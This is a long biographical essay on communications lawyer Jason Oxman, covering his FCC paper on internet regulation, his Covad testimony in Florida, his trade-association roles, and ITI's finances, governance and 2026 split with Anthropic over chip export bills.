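# Jason Oxman: his career from the FCC to the head of the Information Technology Industry Council

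## Legal training and two years at the FCC, 1996 to 1999

Jason Oxman is a communications lawyer who has led the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association for large technology companies, since February 2019. He began as a law clerk in Maine, then joined the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of telephone, cable, broadcast and wireless services. In 1999 he left for Covad, which sold fast internet connections over telephone lines. He later worked at a telecommunications trade association, a public affairs firm, the Consumer Electronics Association (CEA, now the Consumer Technology Association) and, from 2012, the Electronic Transactions Association (ETA), which represents the payments industry.

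A trade association is a non-profit body, funded mainly by its member companies, that represents an industry to governments and often runs events or standards work. ETA had 500 member companies when Oxman ran it, and his job was to speak for them to policymakers, according to *Jason Oxman*, a biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, a think tank separate from ITI). Oxman wrote one long piece of signed work at the FCC, before he ran ETA.

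Congress created the FCC in 1934 to regulate communication by wire and radio. The agency has regulated telephone companies mostly as common carriers, which must serve everyone on reasonable terms. It decided that a business renting out computer time to customers who connect by phone is not a phone company, and it left such "enhanced services", meaning computer services offered over a communications line, outside common carrier regulation. When Congress rewrote the law in 1996, it kept much the same category under the name "information services". The long piece Oxman wrote at the FCC is about the boundary between these services and common carriage. By his own account, his other work there dealt largely with competition in local telephone and broadband markets.

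### Maine, then the Common Carrier Bureau

Oxman earned a B.A. at Amherst College, then a law degree and a master's in mass communication at Boston University. He also worked as a broadcast journalist, according to American Banker's *Jason Oxman leaving ETA for tech council CEO role*; Radio World's *Oxman New VP Communications at CEA* describes him as a radio reporter. From 1996 to 1997 he clerked for the Maine Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court.

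Oxman's *Rebuttal Testimony and Exhibit of Jason D. Oxman* (2001), given for Covad that May in a case before the Florida Public Service Commission, includes a short résumé that is the fullest account of what he did next. He joined the FCC in September 1997 as a staff attorney in the Common Carrier Bureau, where he had "primary responsibility for several aspects" of BellSouth's applications to sell long-distance service in Louisiana and South Carolina. BellSouth, one of the regional companies formed in the 1984 break-up of AT&T, was an incumbent carrier, meaning the established local company that owned the lines into people's homes. Under the 1996 law, such a company could not sell long-distance service in its own region until it had satisfied the FCC that competitors could enter its local markets. The FCC rejected both applications.

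He also claims "a critical role" in several broadband rulemakings, including the one that produced the "cageless collocation" order. Collocation means that a competitor installs its own equipment inside the incumbent's building, where the customers' wires end. An incumbent could make this slow and expensive by insisting on a walled-off cage around each rival's equipment. The order, which the FCC released on March 31, 1999, let rivals install equipment without a cage. He made these claims about his own work as a witness, so they may be slightly overstated.

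In the testimony, Oxman says the FCC named him Counsel for Advanced Communications, in its Office of Plans and Policy, in November 1999. That date cannot be right, because by his own account he had started at Covad that September, and the title page of his working paper *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (1999) already gave him the new title in July. He probably got the year wrong and meant November 1998. That date fits slightly less well with the collocation order, which he lists among his work at the Bureau and which came out four months after he would have left. But rulemakings take a long time, and he could have done his share before he moved. A promotion in the spring of 1999 would also fit, so the year remains an inference.

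### The working paper of July 1999

The working paper includes a disclaimer that its views are Oxman's and not necessarily the FCC's. In it, he also thanks the FCC's chairman, William Kennard, for his support. Patricia Fusco reported in *FCC Staff Favor Cable Network Protection* (1999) that Oxman described the paper to the press as "a defense of the FCC's long standing policy" of not regulating the internet. He uses the word "unregulation" because data services were free of common carrier rules from the start, so there was nothing to deregulate.

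Oxman's account starts in 1966, three years before researchers linked the first machines of the network that grew into the internet. That year the FCC opened a proceeding called the Computer Inquiry to decide whether companies that process data for customers over phone lines should count as common carriers, and whether phone companies that enter the data business should face rules against favoring their own operation. In 1971 the FCC decided not to treat data processing companies as common carriers, because it had found that data processing was widely available and that new firms faced no barriers. It did set rules for phone companies, which could deny their data rivals fairly priced lines or use money from regulated telephone service to undercut them. They had to put their data business in a separate affiliate and serve competitors on the same terms as that affiliate.

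Computer II, a sequel, defined basic and enhanced services in 1980. A basic service is pure "transmission capacity for the movement of information". A service is enhanced if it uses computer processing to act on the format, content, code or protocol of what the customer sends, gives the customer different or restructured information, or lets the customer interact with stored information. With voicemail, for example, the phone call that reaches the mailbox is a basic service and the mailbox itself is an enhanced one.

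Oxman uses an oil analogy to explain the distinction. The telephone line is a pipeline, which carries whatever you put into it unchanged. The internet service provider (ISP) is a refinery partway along, which takes out crude and puts back gasoline. The FCC regulates the pipeline but not the refinery. A third round, Computer III, let phone companies bring their data business back inside the main company under accounting safeguards, but they still had to sell transmission alone to competing data firms at published rates.

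In 1959 Thomas Carter invented the Carterfone, which connected mobile radios to ordinary telephones. AT&T, then the telephone monopoly, forbade customers to attach anything it had not supplied and warned that Carterfone users would face penalties. The FCC struck down the ban in 1968. In 1975 it adopted general technical standards, known as Part 68, and anyone could sell equipment that met them for use on the phone network. This is how modems got into American homes. Oxman thinks the internet probably could not have developed at all without Part 68. That is a strong claim, but it is hard to picture the dial-up boom if every household had needed AT&T's permission to plug in a modem.

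Long-distance companies paid the local phone companies at both ends of a call for each minute. Enhanced service providers also used local lines for interstate traffic, but in 1983 the FCC exempted them from these "access charges" and treated them like any other business customer, with a flat rate for each line. The exemption covered ISPs, so they could charge their own customers a flat price. By 1999 more than 6,000 ISPs offered dial-up service in the United States, and unlimited use cost around $20 a month.

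Oxman contrasts this with Britain, where people paid by the minute for the local call to their ISP and browsed the web knowing that the meter was "ticking". A leased line there could cost upwards of $64,000 a year for one megabit per second, tens of thousands of dollars more than in the US. American ISPs took in over $15 billion in 1998, while ISPs in all of Europe took in $4 billion. The comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of the exemption, which concerned what ISPs paid, whereas the per-minute charge in Britain fell on callers. Oxman also names a second cause, the lack of competition in British leased lines, and Europe and America differed in many other ways in 1998, such as home computer ownership.

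The most contested part of the paper deals with the two technologies that were then replacing dial-up. Digital subscriber line (DSL) service sends data over frequencies on the copper phone line that voice calls do not use, and cable modems send it over the television cable. In 1998 the FCC ruled that the transmission part of DSL was a telecommunications service, which meant that incumbents had to open their networks to rival DSL companies. But in two proceedings early in 1999, one of them about AT&T's purchase of the cable company TCI, the FCC declined to regulate cable internet service for the time being. Oxman presents this as the same market-driven approach that had worked for three decades. His evidence is that the number of cable modems in use rose from 500,000 at the start of the year to nearly a million by the middle. Nobody could tell from this fast growth how many modems there would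 have been if cable companies had had to admit competing ISPs.

Oxman concedes that the line between basic and enhanced services was getting harder to draw. That April, U S WEST, another incumbent, had petitioned the FCC to make companies that carried phone calls over the internet pay access charges, arguing that these calls were no different from any others. Oxman still wants data services to stay unregulated. The table of contents lists this part of the paper as "Pressure for Government Intervention", but the heading in the text is "Resisting Government Intervention".

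The paper ends with three lessons. Regulators should not automatically apply old rules to new technologies, even when the two look or work alike; the FCC, he points out, had not applied broadcast rules to streaming audio and video. When internet services start to replace older ones, the FCC should deregulate the older services rather than extend their rules to the new ones. It should also keep "a watchful eye" out for anticompetitive behavior, but avoid rules based only on speculation about future harm. If a bottleneck appears, the FCC should first ask whether intervention would do more harm than good, and then prefer a remedy for that bottleneck to one for the whole industry.

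The last of these leaves more room for intervention than the word "unregulation" suggests. But Oxman gives no test for telling a real bottleneck from a speculative one, which was the issue in dispute in the summer of 1999. Portland, Oregon, had ordered its cable company to admit competing ISPs, and a federal district court had upheld the city's authority to do so. Everyone in the dispute claimed to support the free market. *Are You Down with OPP and Internet “Unregulation?”*, a comment from the free-market campaign group FreedomWorks, quotes Representative Bob Goodlatte praising "minimal government regulation" in support of a bill that would have made the FCC reverse course and put new rules on cable operators.

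Fusco's article opens by wrongly saying that the paper recommends national rules to protect cable franchises if more municipalities force cable companies to open their networks. Oxman doesn't recommend this or mention municipalities. The idea may have come from Kennard, who complained in June 1999 that there would be "chaos" if each of 30,000 local franchising authorities set its own technical standards. The Alexis de Tocqueville Institution's *Regulating Internet Access* quotes the remark. Oxman does cite a speech that Kennard gave to the cable industry that month. The rest of Fusco's summary, on minimal remedies and old rules for new technologies, matches the paper.

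### How much of this was abstention?

The history Oxman recounts includseveral regulatory interventions. The FCC made AT&T accept other people's equipment. It made phone companies sell transmission to their data rivals at published rates, and later made them give competitors space in their buildings. Subsidies kept phone service cheap enough that over 94 percent of homes had it in 1998. Oxman acknowledges the role of regulation, crediting the "openness of the telecommunications network, mandated by the FCC", with giving the internet its way into American homes. In terms of his own analogy, the FCC left the refineries alone but heavily regulated the pipeline the whole time. With cable it chose to regulate neither, and it is hard to see that as a continuation of thirty years of policy.

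Two law professors, Mark Lemley and Lawrence Lessig, made much the same point to the FCC a few months later, when AT&T wanted to buy another cable company, MediaOne. In *The End of End-to-End*, the law review version of their argument, Lemley and Lessig (2001) date the filing to December 1999. They had filed a first version by November 10, the date of Lessig's email in McCullagh's mailing-list post *Larry Lessig and Mark Lemley on AT&T MediaOne merger* (1999). They never cite Oxman. The official policy they mainly criticize is the "regulatory restraint" that the FCC's Cable Services Bureau defended in *Broadband Today*, an October 1999 report.

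Lemley and Lessig start from the end-to-end principle, which holds that a network should be simple and general and let the people at its edges decide what to run over it. The old telephone network worked differently, because AT&T decided what anyone could attach or offer. In their account, government action changed this, beginning with the Carterfone ruling and ending with the 1984 break-up. Without it, they argue, the internet as we know it would have been impossible. AT&T's cable system threatened to bring the old arrangement back, because subscribers had to take AT&T's own ISP with the connection. They quote an AT&T executive, Daniel Somers, on whether customers could stream video from competing providers. He said the company had not spent $56 billion on cable "to have the blood sucked out of our vein". Lemley and Lessig worried more about inventors who would never start because one company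 could keep their product off the network.

Their argument about waiting bears directly on Oxman's third lesson. They say that once a cable company has merged its ISP into its network, separating the two is much harder than keeping them separate would have been. Independent ISPs that have gone out of business do not come back when the regulator changes its mind. Nobody can observe the inventions that a closed network prevented, so a regulator watching for harm may not see it.

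Critics had decent replies. The law professor James Speta argued that cable companies would open their networks without being forced to, because customers value a connection more when they can get more over it. Lemley and Lessig answered that the companies had already closed their networks. Speta and others also feared that cable companies would build more slowly if they could not keep the full profits. Lemley and Lessig called this "a fair point" but responded that the companies could still charge consumers what they liked for the wire itself. That is plausible, but they did not prove it. Their best evidence was a study of ten telecommunications innovations by Howard Shelanski, who found faster deployment in competitive markets but cautioned that his data did not prove causation.

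Much of the disagreement depended on what counted as the market. The Cable Services Bureau put cable's share of internet access at 3 percent, too small to justify intervention, according to Next TV's *FCC Restates Access Forbearance Call*. Lemley and Lessig counted only broadband and arrived at 70 percent for 2000. Both figures can be right. The first makes Oxman's patience look sensible. The second suggests that the bottleneck already existed for many households, especially those more than about three miles from an upgraded telephone exchange, where DSL did not reach. Lemley and Lessig have the stronger argument about the history, largely because Oxman's own account supports them, but the arguments over what to do about cable in 1999 were more evenly matched.

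In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled in the Portland case and divided cable internet service much as Oxman had divided dial-up, into an information service and an underlying telecommunications service. By 2007, however, the FCC had declined to make cable companies share their lines and had dropped the sharing requirement for DSL, according to Technology Liberation Front's *A Look Back at Lessig and Lemley* (2007). This put the two technologies on an equal footing by loosening the rules on the older network, as Oxman had recommended in his second lesson. Oxman had left the FCC in September 1999 for Covad, which reached its customers over lines leased from incumbent carriers.

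## From Covad to the payments industry, 1999 to 2019

The incumbent phone companies that leased lines to Covad also competed with it by selling DSL themselves. Much of Oxman's work at Covad concerned what the law could require those companies to do.

Charles McMinn and two colleagues founded Covad in October 1996, a few months after Congress opened local telephone markets to competition. By April 2001 it had more than 320,000 subscribers, half of them households, and its network could reach nearly half the homes in America. These figures come from *Prepared Testimony of Charles McMinn* (2001), which he gave to a House committee as Covad's chairman.

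### Line sharing

Until late 1999, Covad could not add DSL to a household's existing phone line, as an incumbent phone company could. It had to lease a whole line, so a customer who wanted Covad's DSL had to pay for a second one. Otherwise, Covad would have had to sell telephone service as well and persuade people to switch.

On November 18, 1999, the FCC ordered incumbent phone companies to lease the data frequencies on their lines separately from the voice frequencies. A household in Miami could now keep BellSouth for its calls and buy DSL from Covad on the same wire. Covad and two similar companies, NorthPoint and Rhythms, had argued for this "line sharing" rule. Oxman had been at Covad for only two months, so he probably deserves little of the credit.

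The incumbents had told the FCC that Covad could team up with a company that sold voice service, or buy new equipment that carried calls over DSL. The FCC thought neither option was good enough, according to Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering's *FCC Imposes “Line Sharing” Requirement* (1999), a law firm's bulletin, because a company should not have to enter two markets to compete in one. It also dismissed a warning that different power sources on one line could reduce call quality. Observers worried about competition in ordinary phone service raised a better objection. A newcomer that sold only DSL would get its part of the line for next to nothing, while one that sold calls paid for the whole line, which gave newcomers good reason not to offer voice service.

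"Next to nothing" is about right for the price, because the FCC planned to tie it to the share of the line's cost that incumbents charged to their own DSL service, which in most cases was close to zero. An incumbent that let its own DSL service use the line for free could hardly charge Covad for the same use.

Covad soon depended on the rule. In 2001 the House was considering the Tauzin-Dingell bill, which would have restored the sharing rules for high-speed data that were in force on January 1, 1999, before line sharing existed. McMinn said that Covad would then have to stop selling to households, and that about 50,000 of its residential lines could go dead. He also credited companies like his with pushing the incumbents into DSL. By his count, there were no DSL lines in 1996, about 38,000 in 1998 and 2.3 million at the end of 2000. The timing fits, but McMinn dismissed competition from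 cable modems, which were spreading fast in the same years and also gave the phone companies a reason to hurry.

Congress did not pass the bill, but the sharing rules shrank anyway. *Bundles of Trouble*, a critical account from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reports that courts rejected the rules twice and that the FCC then voted 3–2, with its chairman dissenting, to reduce what incumbents had to share for broadband.

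### The Florida case

In 2001 Oxman was Covad's senior counsel, based in Washington. He directed its advocacy before federal agencies and argued its case to state commissions and Congress. He also often dealt with the incumbents over interconnection agreements, the contracts under which Covad leased lines and equipment space. A typical agreement ran to hundreds of pages. If the companies could not agree on terms, the 1996 law let either ask the state regulator to decide. Covad did this in Florida in December 2000, when it had 35 unresolved points with BellSouth, whose long-distance applications Oxman had worked on at the FCC.

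Oxman was a substitute witness for Thomas Koutsky, the Covad lawyer who wrote the original testimony and then left the company. Oxman adopted Koutsky's 27 pages and added 12 of his own in May 2001. Koutsky's main argument contrasts Covad's negotiation with BellSouth with buying a car. A car buyer who dislikes the price can try another dealer, and the dealer can wait for another buyer. Covad could not do business in BellSouth's territory at all without an agreement, while BellSouth had "nothing to gain and everything to lose" by helping a competitor get started. Koutsky concluded that the regulator had to oversee every part of the contract, including what look like ordinary business terms.

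BellSouth's lawyer, Michael Twomey, gave a reasonable answer at the hearing in Tallahassee on June 27. Other competitors could adopt the terms of any contract BellSouth signed, so it might have to offer all of them any concession it made to Covad. The transcript is the Florida Public Service Commission's *Petition by DIECA Communications, Inc. d/b/a Covad Communications Company for Arbitration* (2001).

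Oxman spent most of his time on the stand discussing liability. BellSouth wanted to cap its liability for a failure at the cost of the service it had not provided. If it never delivered a line that Covad had ordered, it would not bill Covad for the line, but Covad could recover nothing else. Oxman testified that this gave BellSouth a "perverse incentive" to withhold lines. Covad wanted to keep the clause from the two companies' 1998 contract, which lifted the cap for gross negligence, willful misconduct and any failure to honor a material part of the agreement. When BellSouth called its own version standard in the industry, Oxman pointed out that it had quoted only its own tariffs, and he attached excerpts from Covad's contracts with other incumbents that gave those companies less protection.

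Covad doubted that fines would work as an alternative. McMinn had told Congress that when regulators fined Verizon more than $13 million for losing competitors' orders, Verizon earned the money back in three hours.

The cross-examination went badly. Oxman said in his opening summary that BellSouth would owe only a refund even if it denied Covad lines "negligently and willfully". But BellSouth had already offered to exempt gross negligence and intentional misconduct from the cap. The offer appears in the Florida Public Service Commission's *Prehearing Order* (2001), issued six days earlier, and Oxman acknowledged in his own written testimony that BellSouth "seems to be willing" to accept this. When BellSouth's other lawyer, James Meza, pressed him, Oxman agreed that BellSouth had made the offer, then denied it, then asked to see the document. The presiding commissioner, Lila Jaber, stepped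 in because she didn't think any of them were "on the same page", and Oxman told her that the cap would cover only simple negligence. He later said that he had not taken part in the contract negotiations with BellSouth, which probably explains much of the confusion.

That left ordinary breach of contract. Another commissioner, Michael Palecki, asked whether Covad's real worry was losing customers. Someone orders DSL from Covad, waits a month for BellSouth to hook up the line, and buys DSL from BellSouth instead. BellSouth has gained a customer by breaking its contract, and a refund for one line doesn't come close to making up for Covad's lost customer. Oxman said that was the concern. This argument is much stronger than the one he opened with, because it works even if nobody at BellSouth meant any harm. He conceded that Covad could reasonably limit its own liability to the ISPs that bought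 its service.

Covad lost on this point. The Florida Public Service Commission's *Final Order on Arbitration* (2001), issued that October, declined to impose uncapped liability for a material breach. The commissioners held that they could impose only terms needed to carry out the interconnection sections of the 1996 law, and that those sections do not list "liquidated damages". They had reached the same result in March in a case between BellSouth and MCI, a much larger carrier. Oxman had tried to head off this argument in his written testimony. He said that the section on leasing out parts of the network doesn't mention lines into homes either, and Covad could hardly be barred from bringing disputes about those. The commission's reasoning is also odd because liquidated damages are a sum that the parties fix in advance, whereas Covad was asking for a chance to prove its actual losses in court.

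Covad also asked BellSouth for a contractual promise of equal treatment during strikes, and for consultation whenever a strike looked imminent. Oxman wrote that Covad had learned "the hard way" from a long strike at Verizon that the Bell companies look after their own retail customers before their wholesale ones. BellSouth replied that it would treat everyone equally anyway, that it did not have the staff to consult every competitor during a strike, and that the timing of its union negotiations made the question moot. The two companies settled the issue before the hearing and withdrew it.

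The remaining dispute was over the right to adopt another carrier's contract, or "opt in". An FCC rule gave Covad this right, but BellSouth wanted to stop carriers from adopting a contract in its last six months. Oxman argued that Covad could use an expiring contract as a stopgap. Covad was asking the commission to make BellSouth install lines within three days, and expected to wait up to six months for a decision. If BellSouth promised a competitor five-day installation in the meantime, Covad could adopt those terms while still seeking three-day installation. A contract with little time left would suit Covad because it would not be held to the slower terms for long.

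Oxman estimated that BellSouth's restriction would put about 25 percent of its contracts out of reach at any given time. Most of them ran for two years, and the restriction covered six months, a quarter of that term. This calculation works if the starting dates are spread evenly. If BellSouth had signed most of its contracts in the same few months, the share out of reach would swing from almost none to almost all. The estimate also doesn't measure how much Covad would lose, since a newer contract might contain the same terms as an expiring one.

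His legal argument was weaker. He had written that the FCC's rule allowed only two exceptions, changed costs and technical infeasibility. On the stand he agreed that the same rule requires incumbents to keep contracts available for "a reasonable period of time", and that Maryland's regulator had found that a request made two and a half years into a three-year contract came too late. He argued that the FCC had been thinking of changes in technology and prices, so BellSouth should have to show in each case that a contract was out of date. When asked whether it would be reasonable to opt in a week before a contract expired, Oxman said it depended on the circumstances. The commission's October order does not list this issue among those still to be decided, so the companies probably settled it after the hearing.

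### CompTel and the telephone mergers

Oxman's official biographies describe him as a former vice president of a Silicon Valley technology company and then general counsel of an unnamed trade association. The company is almost certainly Covad, which would have promoted him some time after the Florida hearing. The date he left is uncertain.

The association was probably CompTel or one that merged into it. The *Opening Brief of CLEC Petitioners and Intervenor in Support*, which competitive carriers filed against an FCC order, lists Oxman at "CompTel/ALTS" and lists different lawyers for Covad. CompTel (the Competitive Telecommunications Association) and ALTS (the Association for Local Telecommunications Services) both represented companies that competed with the incumbents, and the double name reflects their merger. According to *CompTel, AT&T and The Tunney Act*, an opinion column (Sims, 2006),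 Oxman was CompTel's senior vice president for legal and international affairs until a few months before September 2006. He may have been general counsel earlier, perhaps at ALTS.

CompTel was then fighting two large mergers: the purchase of AT&T by SBC, an incumbent, and Verizon's purchase of MCI. The Justice Department sued over both deals and settled both cases at the same time. It was mainly concerned about office buildings where the number of companies with their own line would fall from two to one, and the settlements required the merged companies to give up some unused lines there. Under the Tunney Act of 1974, a federal judge must decide whether such a settlement is in the public interest.

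CompTel (2006) told the court that these were not. The case concerned high-capacity lines that businesses and other carriers lease within a city, and CompTel thought the department was wrong to examine them building by building. SBC offered big discounts to carriers that committed a large share of their business across its whole region, so a competitor with a cheap line into one building could not easily win those customers away. The department replied that a single building can be a market because a tenant won't move offices to save money on its phone bill. That is true, but it doesn't address the discounts, which tied the price in one building to what a carrier bought in all the others.

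CompTel also cited the department's own figures to show how dominant SBC was. In 2004 SBC had sold $4.4 billion worth of these lines, while AT&T had sold $90 million worth in SBC's region. But AT&T's share of those combined sales was only about 2 percent, so the merger may have removed little competition. CompTel's stronger point was that AT&T was also a customer, committed to buying at least $765 million worth of lines from SBC. Once SBC owned AT&T and Verizon owned MCI, the two incumbents would be among each other's largest customers as well as competitors. Each could see how much the other was selling, which would make it easier to keep prices up.

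Given his job, Oxman probably worked on this campaign, and he kept arguing the case after he left. By September 2006 he was managing director of Law Media Group, a public affairs firm, where he wrote an overview accusing the Justice Department of choosing "to rubber stamp approval". He hoped that the judge would end "this era of Bell favoritism". Sims, who disliked Oxman's politics and writing, replied that Oxman would have called the review fair if he had liked the result. Sims may have been right, but that does not affect whether the settlements were adequate.

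In his 1999 paper, Oxman wanted the FCC to avoid rules based on speculation about future harm, but at CompTel his side asked a judge to act on a prediction. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because he had never objected to regulating the telephone line itself, the pipeline in his analogy, which both Covad and CompTel's members needed access to.

### Consumer electronics and payments

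Oxman moved to the Consumer Electronics Association later in 2006. Radio World reported that he was the association's new vice president of communications. He went on to lead several departments, and by April 2012 he was senior vice president of industry affairs.

Oxman became chief executive of the Electronic Transactions Association (ETA) on May 7, 2012, as Eggerton reported in *CEA's Oxman to Head Electronic Transactions Association*. ETA's traditional members are merchant acquirers, which sign up shops to accept cards and process the payments so that the money reaches the shops' bank accounts. Under Oxman, the association expanded to cover newer payment technologies and the legal questions they raised, according to Digital Transactions' *Oxman Will Leave the ETA to Head up the Information Technology Industry*. It lobbied, offered education to members and held an annual expo.

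At Covad, Oxman had argued for closer regulation of the company's suppliers, whereas ETA's members mostly wanted regulators to leave them alone. In 2015 ETA led the creation of "payments caucuses" in the House and the Senate, groups of legislators with a shared interest in payments. Digital Transactions describes their purpose as slowing the growth of payments regulation.

In 2018 Oxman testified before Congress about Operation Choke Point, an Obama administration program that targeted fraudulent merchants by suing the companies that processed their payments. The approach makes good sense because a fraudulent merchant can change its name but still needs a company to process its card payments, and one processor may serve many such merchants. But a processor that has to answer for its customers' fraud may also drop lawful businesses that look risky. The program had already ended when Oxman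 testified, and he warned of threats to the industry that remained. In Florida he had wanted a company to pay in full for its own failures, whereas this program held processors responsible for their merchants' fraud, though some processors presumably knew about it.

At the same hearing he asked for a limited-purpose national bank charter for financial technology companies. The charter would let a company operate under one federal license instead of getting permission state by state, which would clearly help a business that sells online to the whole country. The argument against it is that federal law would override (preempt) some state rules for these companies, including limits on what lenders can charge. Whether customers benefited would depend on how strict the federal regulator was.

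In a farewell statement when Oxman left, ETA's chairman, Kevin Jones, said that he had "doubled the size of the organization" in seven years. Digital Transactions confirms that membership grew, to about 500 companies. If Jones meant members, ETA would have had about 250 in 2012, but he gave no starting figure, and "size" could also mean revenue or staff. His claim is best read as praise unless figures from 2012 support it.

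## The move to ITI in 2019, and how ITI works

Dean Garfield announced in November 2018 that he would step down as ITI's chief executive, opening the job that Oxman left ETA to take. Garfield had led ITI since 2009, after working for the music and film industries' trade associations. CEO Update's *Garfield to step down as ITI head* cited a Politico report that he was going to run global public policy at Netflix, and Netflix confirmed the move that month. He still held that job in October 2024, when Netflix said he was leaving, according to Reuters' *Netflix communications chief and global public policy executives to exit* (2024).

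After the vacancy arose in 2018, a committee of representatives from member companies looked for his successor, with help from the recruiting firm Heidrick & Struggles. Brian Huseman, Amazon's vice president of public policy and the vice chair of ITI's board, led the committee. On January 24, 2019, ITI announced that the board had elected Oxman, who would start at the end of February (Bryant, *ITI chooses another tech association leader as CEO*, 2019).

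The exact day he started is less clear. Leadership Connect's *Payments technology expert to lead ITI* says the appointment took effect on the day of the announcement, which is almost certainly a mistake, because Oxman was still running ETA. His interim replacement there took over on February 22, according to American Banker's *Electronic Transactions Association names interim chief*. ITI's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Information Technology Industry Council Ltd*, list Garfield as chief executive through February 1, which leaves a gap of about three weeks.

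Huseman praised Oxman's "collaborative and pragmatic leadership" at ETA and said that ITI wanted to build on its existing advocacy. Oxman said he wanted to "grow its influential voice in the United States and across the globe". Such statements are routine when an association names a new chief executive, and they are less informative than the changes ITI had made a few months earlier. Late in 2018 it changed its strategy and dissolved the IT Alliance for Public Sector, its formal arm for public sector advocacy, and some experienced executives left, according to Nextgov's *Tech Industry Group Names New Leader*.

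ITI continued the work. NASCIO's *Information Technology Industry Council*, a directory entry from the association of state government technology chiefs, describes an ITI public sector team that tries to improve how federal, state and local governments buy technology. ITI seems to have moved this work into the main organization. Either way, the decision came before Oxman's appointment, so he was not responsible for it.

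### From office appliances to AI companies

ITI was more than a century old when Oxman arrived. Manufacturers founded it in Chicago in 1916 as the National Association of Office Appliance Manufacturers. It became the Office Equipment Manufacturers Institute in 1929, the Business Equipment Manufacturers Association in 1961, and the Computer and Business Equipment Manufacturers Association in 1973. It took its present name in 1994.

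ITI had about 70 members in January 2019. In June 2026 Mike Flynn, an ITI senior vice president, told the Senate banking committee that the group represented 80 companies. *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026) describes them as chipmakers and chip designers, leading AI labs, cloud providers and developers of AI applications. That description suited a hearing about AI but leaves out a good part of the membership.

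In March 2022, ITI's members included chip companies such as Intel, AMD and Qualcomm, makers of computers and network equipment such as Dell and Cisco, and software companies such as Oracle and Salesforce. Visa and Mastercard, whose business Oxman knew from ETA, were also members, as were Toyota and the accounting firm Ernst & Young. ITI often speaks about American leadership in technology, but many of its dues-paying members were foreign, and some competed with American companies. The foreign members included Samsung and SK Hynix from South Korea, TSMC from Taiwan, SAP and Siemens from Germany, Ericsson from Sweden, Tata Consultancy Services from India and Lenovo from China.

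Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were on the 2022 list, while Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were not. All four have been members at some point since:

- Google was a member in late 2018, according to CEO Update, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) names it as one in September 2026. It may have left and come back, or the copy of the 2022 list may be incomplete.
- Nvidia and OpenAI were members by early 2026, according to Telecomlive's *AI safeguards*, and Axios still counts both in September.
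- Anthropic left in September 2026. It was probably still a member that June, because Flynn's testimony cites one of its cybersecurity programs as an example of what "ITI member companies" were doing.

### Dues, growth and pay

ITI gets most of its money from members' dues. In the year to November 2024, dues made up $17.3 million of its $22.2 million in revenue, according to Association Insight's *Information Technology Industry Council*. The rest came mainly from fees for services and programs, and from investments. ITI spent $21 million that year, including about $11.9 million on salaries.

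If 80 members had shared those dues equally, each would have paid about $216,000. The consulting firm Accenture paid $250,000, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships*. Other members may pay much more or much less.

ETA took in $7.2 million in 2016, including income from its annual expo, or roughly $14,000 for each of its 500 or so members. ITI took in nearly $200,000 per member in 2017. Oxman therefore moved from an association with many small payers to one with a few large ones. When a typical member quits, ITI loses about 1 percent of its budget, so it can absorb the loss of one company but would struggle if ten left over the same issue.

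The $14 million in revenue that the press reported in January 2019 was for the year to November 2017. ITI took in $15 million the following year, the last full one before Oxman arrived. Revenue grew by 49 percent over the next six years, while American consumer prices rose by about 25 percent. Over the previous seven years, under Garfield, revenue had grown by 52 percent and prices by about 11 percent. After inflation, ITI has therefore grown more slowly under Oxman than under Garfield. About four-fifths of the growth under Oxman came by the end of 2021.

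ITI's net assets grew much faster, from $4.2 million in November 2018 to $14.2 million six years later. That was enough to cover about eight months of spending, up from a little over three.

Oxman's pay in the latest of these filings is $1,340,531, plus $122,225 in other compensation. These figures are for 2023, because American tax forms report pay for the calendar year that ended during the fiscal year. Garfield earned $966,322 in 2018. In both cases, the chief executive's pay was a little over 6 percent of ITI's revenue. Oxman's pay has risen by nearly $100,000 a year since 2020.

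### How members reach a common position

Oxman answers to a board of directors who come from member companies and are not paid by ITI. The chair usually changes every year or two, and by the end of 2024 Oxman had worked under six. The second was Huseman, who had led the search when ITI hired Oxman.

Groups of specialists from the member companies do much of the detailed policy work. Lang (2023), who ran one of these groups, ITI's AI Futures Initiative, told a House committee that it brought together members' technical and policy experts to deal with questions about AI as they came up.

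The members' interests often differ. A company that sells chips wants as many customers as possible, while a company that trains AI models on those chips may be glad if its foreign rivals can't get them. In his testimony, Flynn described AI as a "stack" of interdependent layers, from chips and data centers up to applications, and warned that a rule aimed at one layer would affect the others. This argument is true but incomplete, and it is convenient for an association with members in every layer because it gives each of them a reason to oppose rules that mainly affect others.

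Members probably find it easier to agree to oppose a proposal than to support one. If a bill would hurt ten members badly and the other seventy hardly care, the ten will usually get their way. To support a bill, the members have to agree on what it should say.

In September 2026 this process failed to keep a member from leaving. On September 3, ITI asked the armed services committees of the House and Senate to take three export control bills out of the annual defense bill. The Chip Security Act would make companies track the AI chips they sell abroad, the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review some export licenses for advanced chips, and the MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic, which supported all three, ended its membership.

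An ITI spokesperson told Axios that opposing the bills was "the broad consensus position of the ITI membership", but did not say how many members agreed or disagreed. Anthropic may have been the only member that disagreed, or others may have disagreed but cared less or kept quiet. The statement also described the membership as "aligned", but Anthropic had left by then.

Anthropic stayed in ITI for three months after Flynn criticized the Chip Security Act before the Senate in June. Membership had been useful to the company. When the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a contract dispute earlier in the year, ITI sent a letter expressing concern, Telecomlive reported. ITI could defend Anthropic in that dispute without hurting other members, several of which were investors in the company or might one day have a contract dispute of their own. On chip exports, any position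 ITI took would hurt some of its members.

A letter Oxman signs for ITI therefore reflects what most of these companies are willing to accept. It may not be his own view, and some members may strongly disagree with it.

### Lobbying, standards and work abroad

ITI has its own government affairs staff, and two outside Washington firms, Tiber Creek Group and Fierce Government Relations, have also registered to lobby for it. In the first quarter of 2024, ITI paid Tiber Creek $50,000 for work that included international trade, according to ProPublica. One of the firm's lobbyists on the account had been a congressman's chief of staff until 2023.

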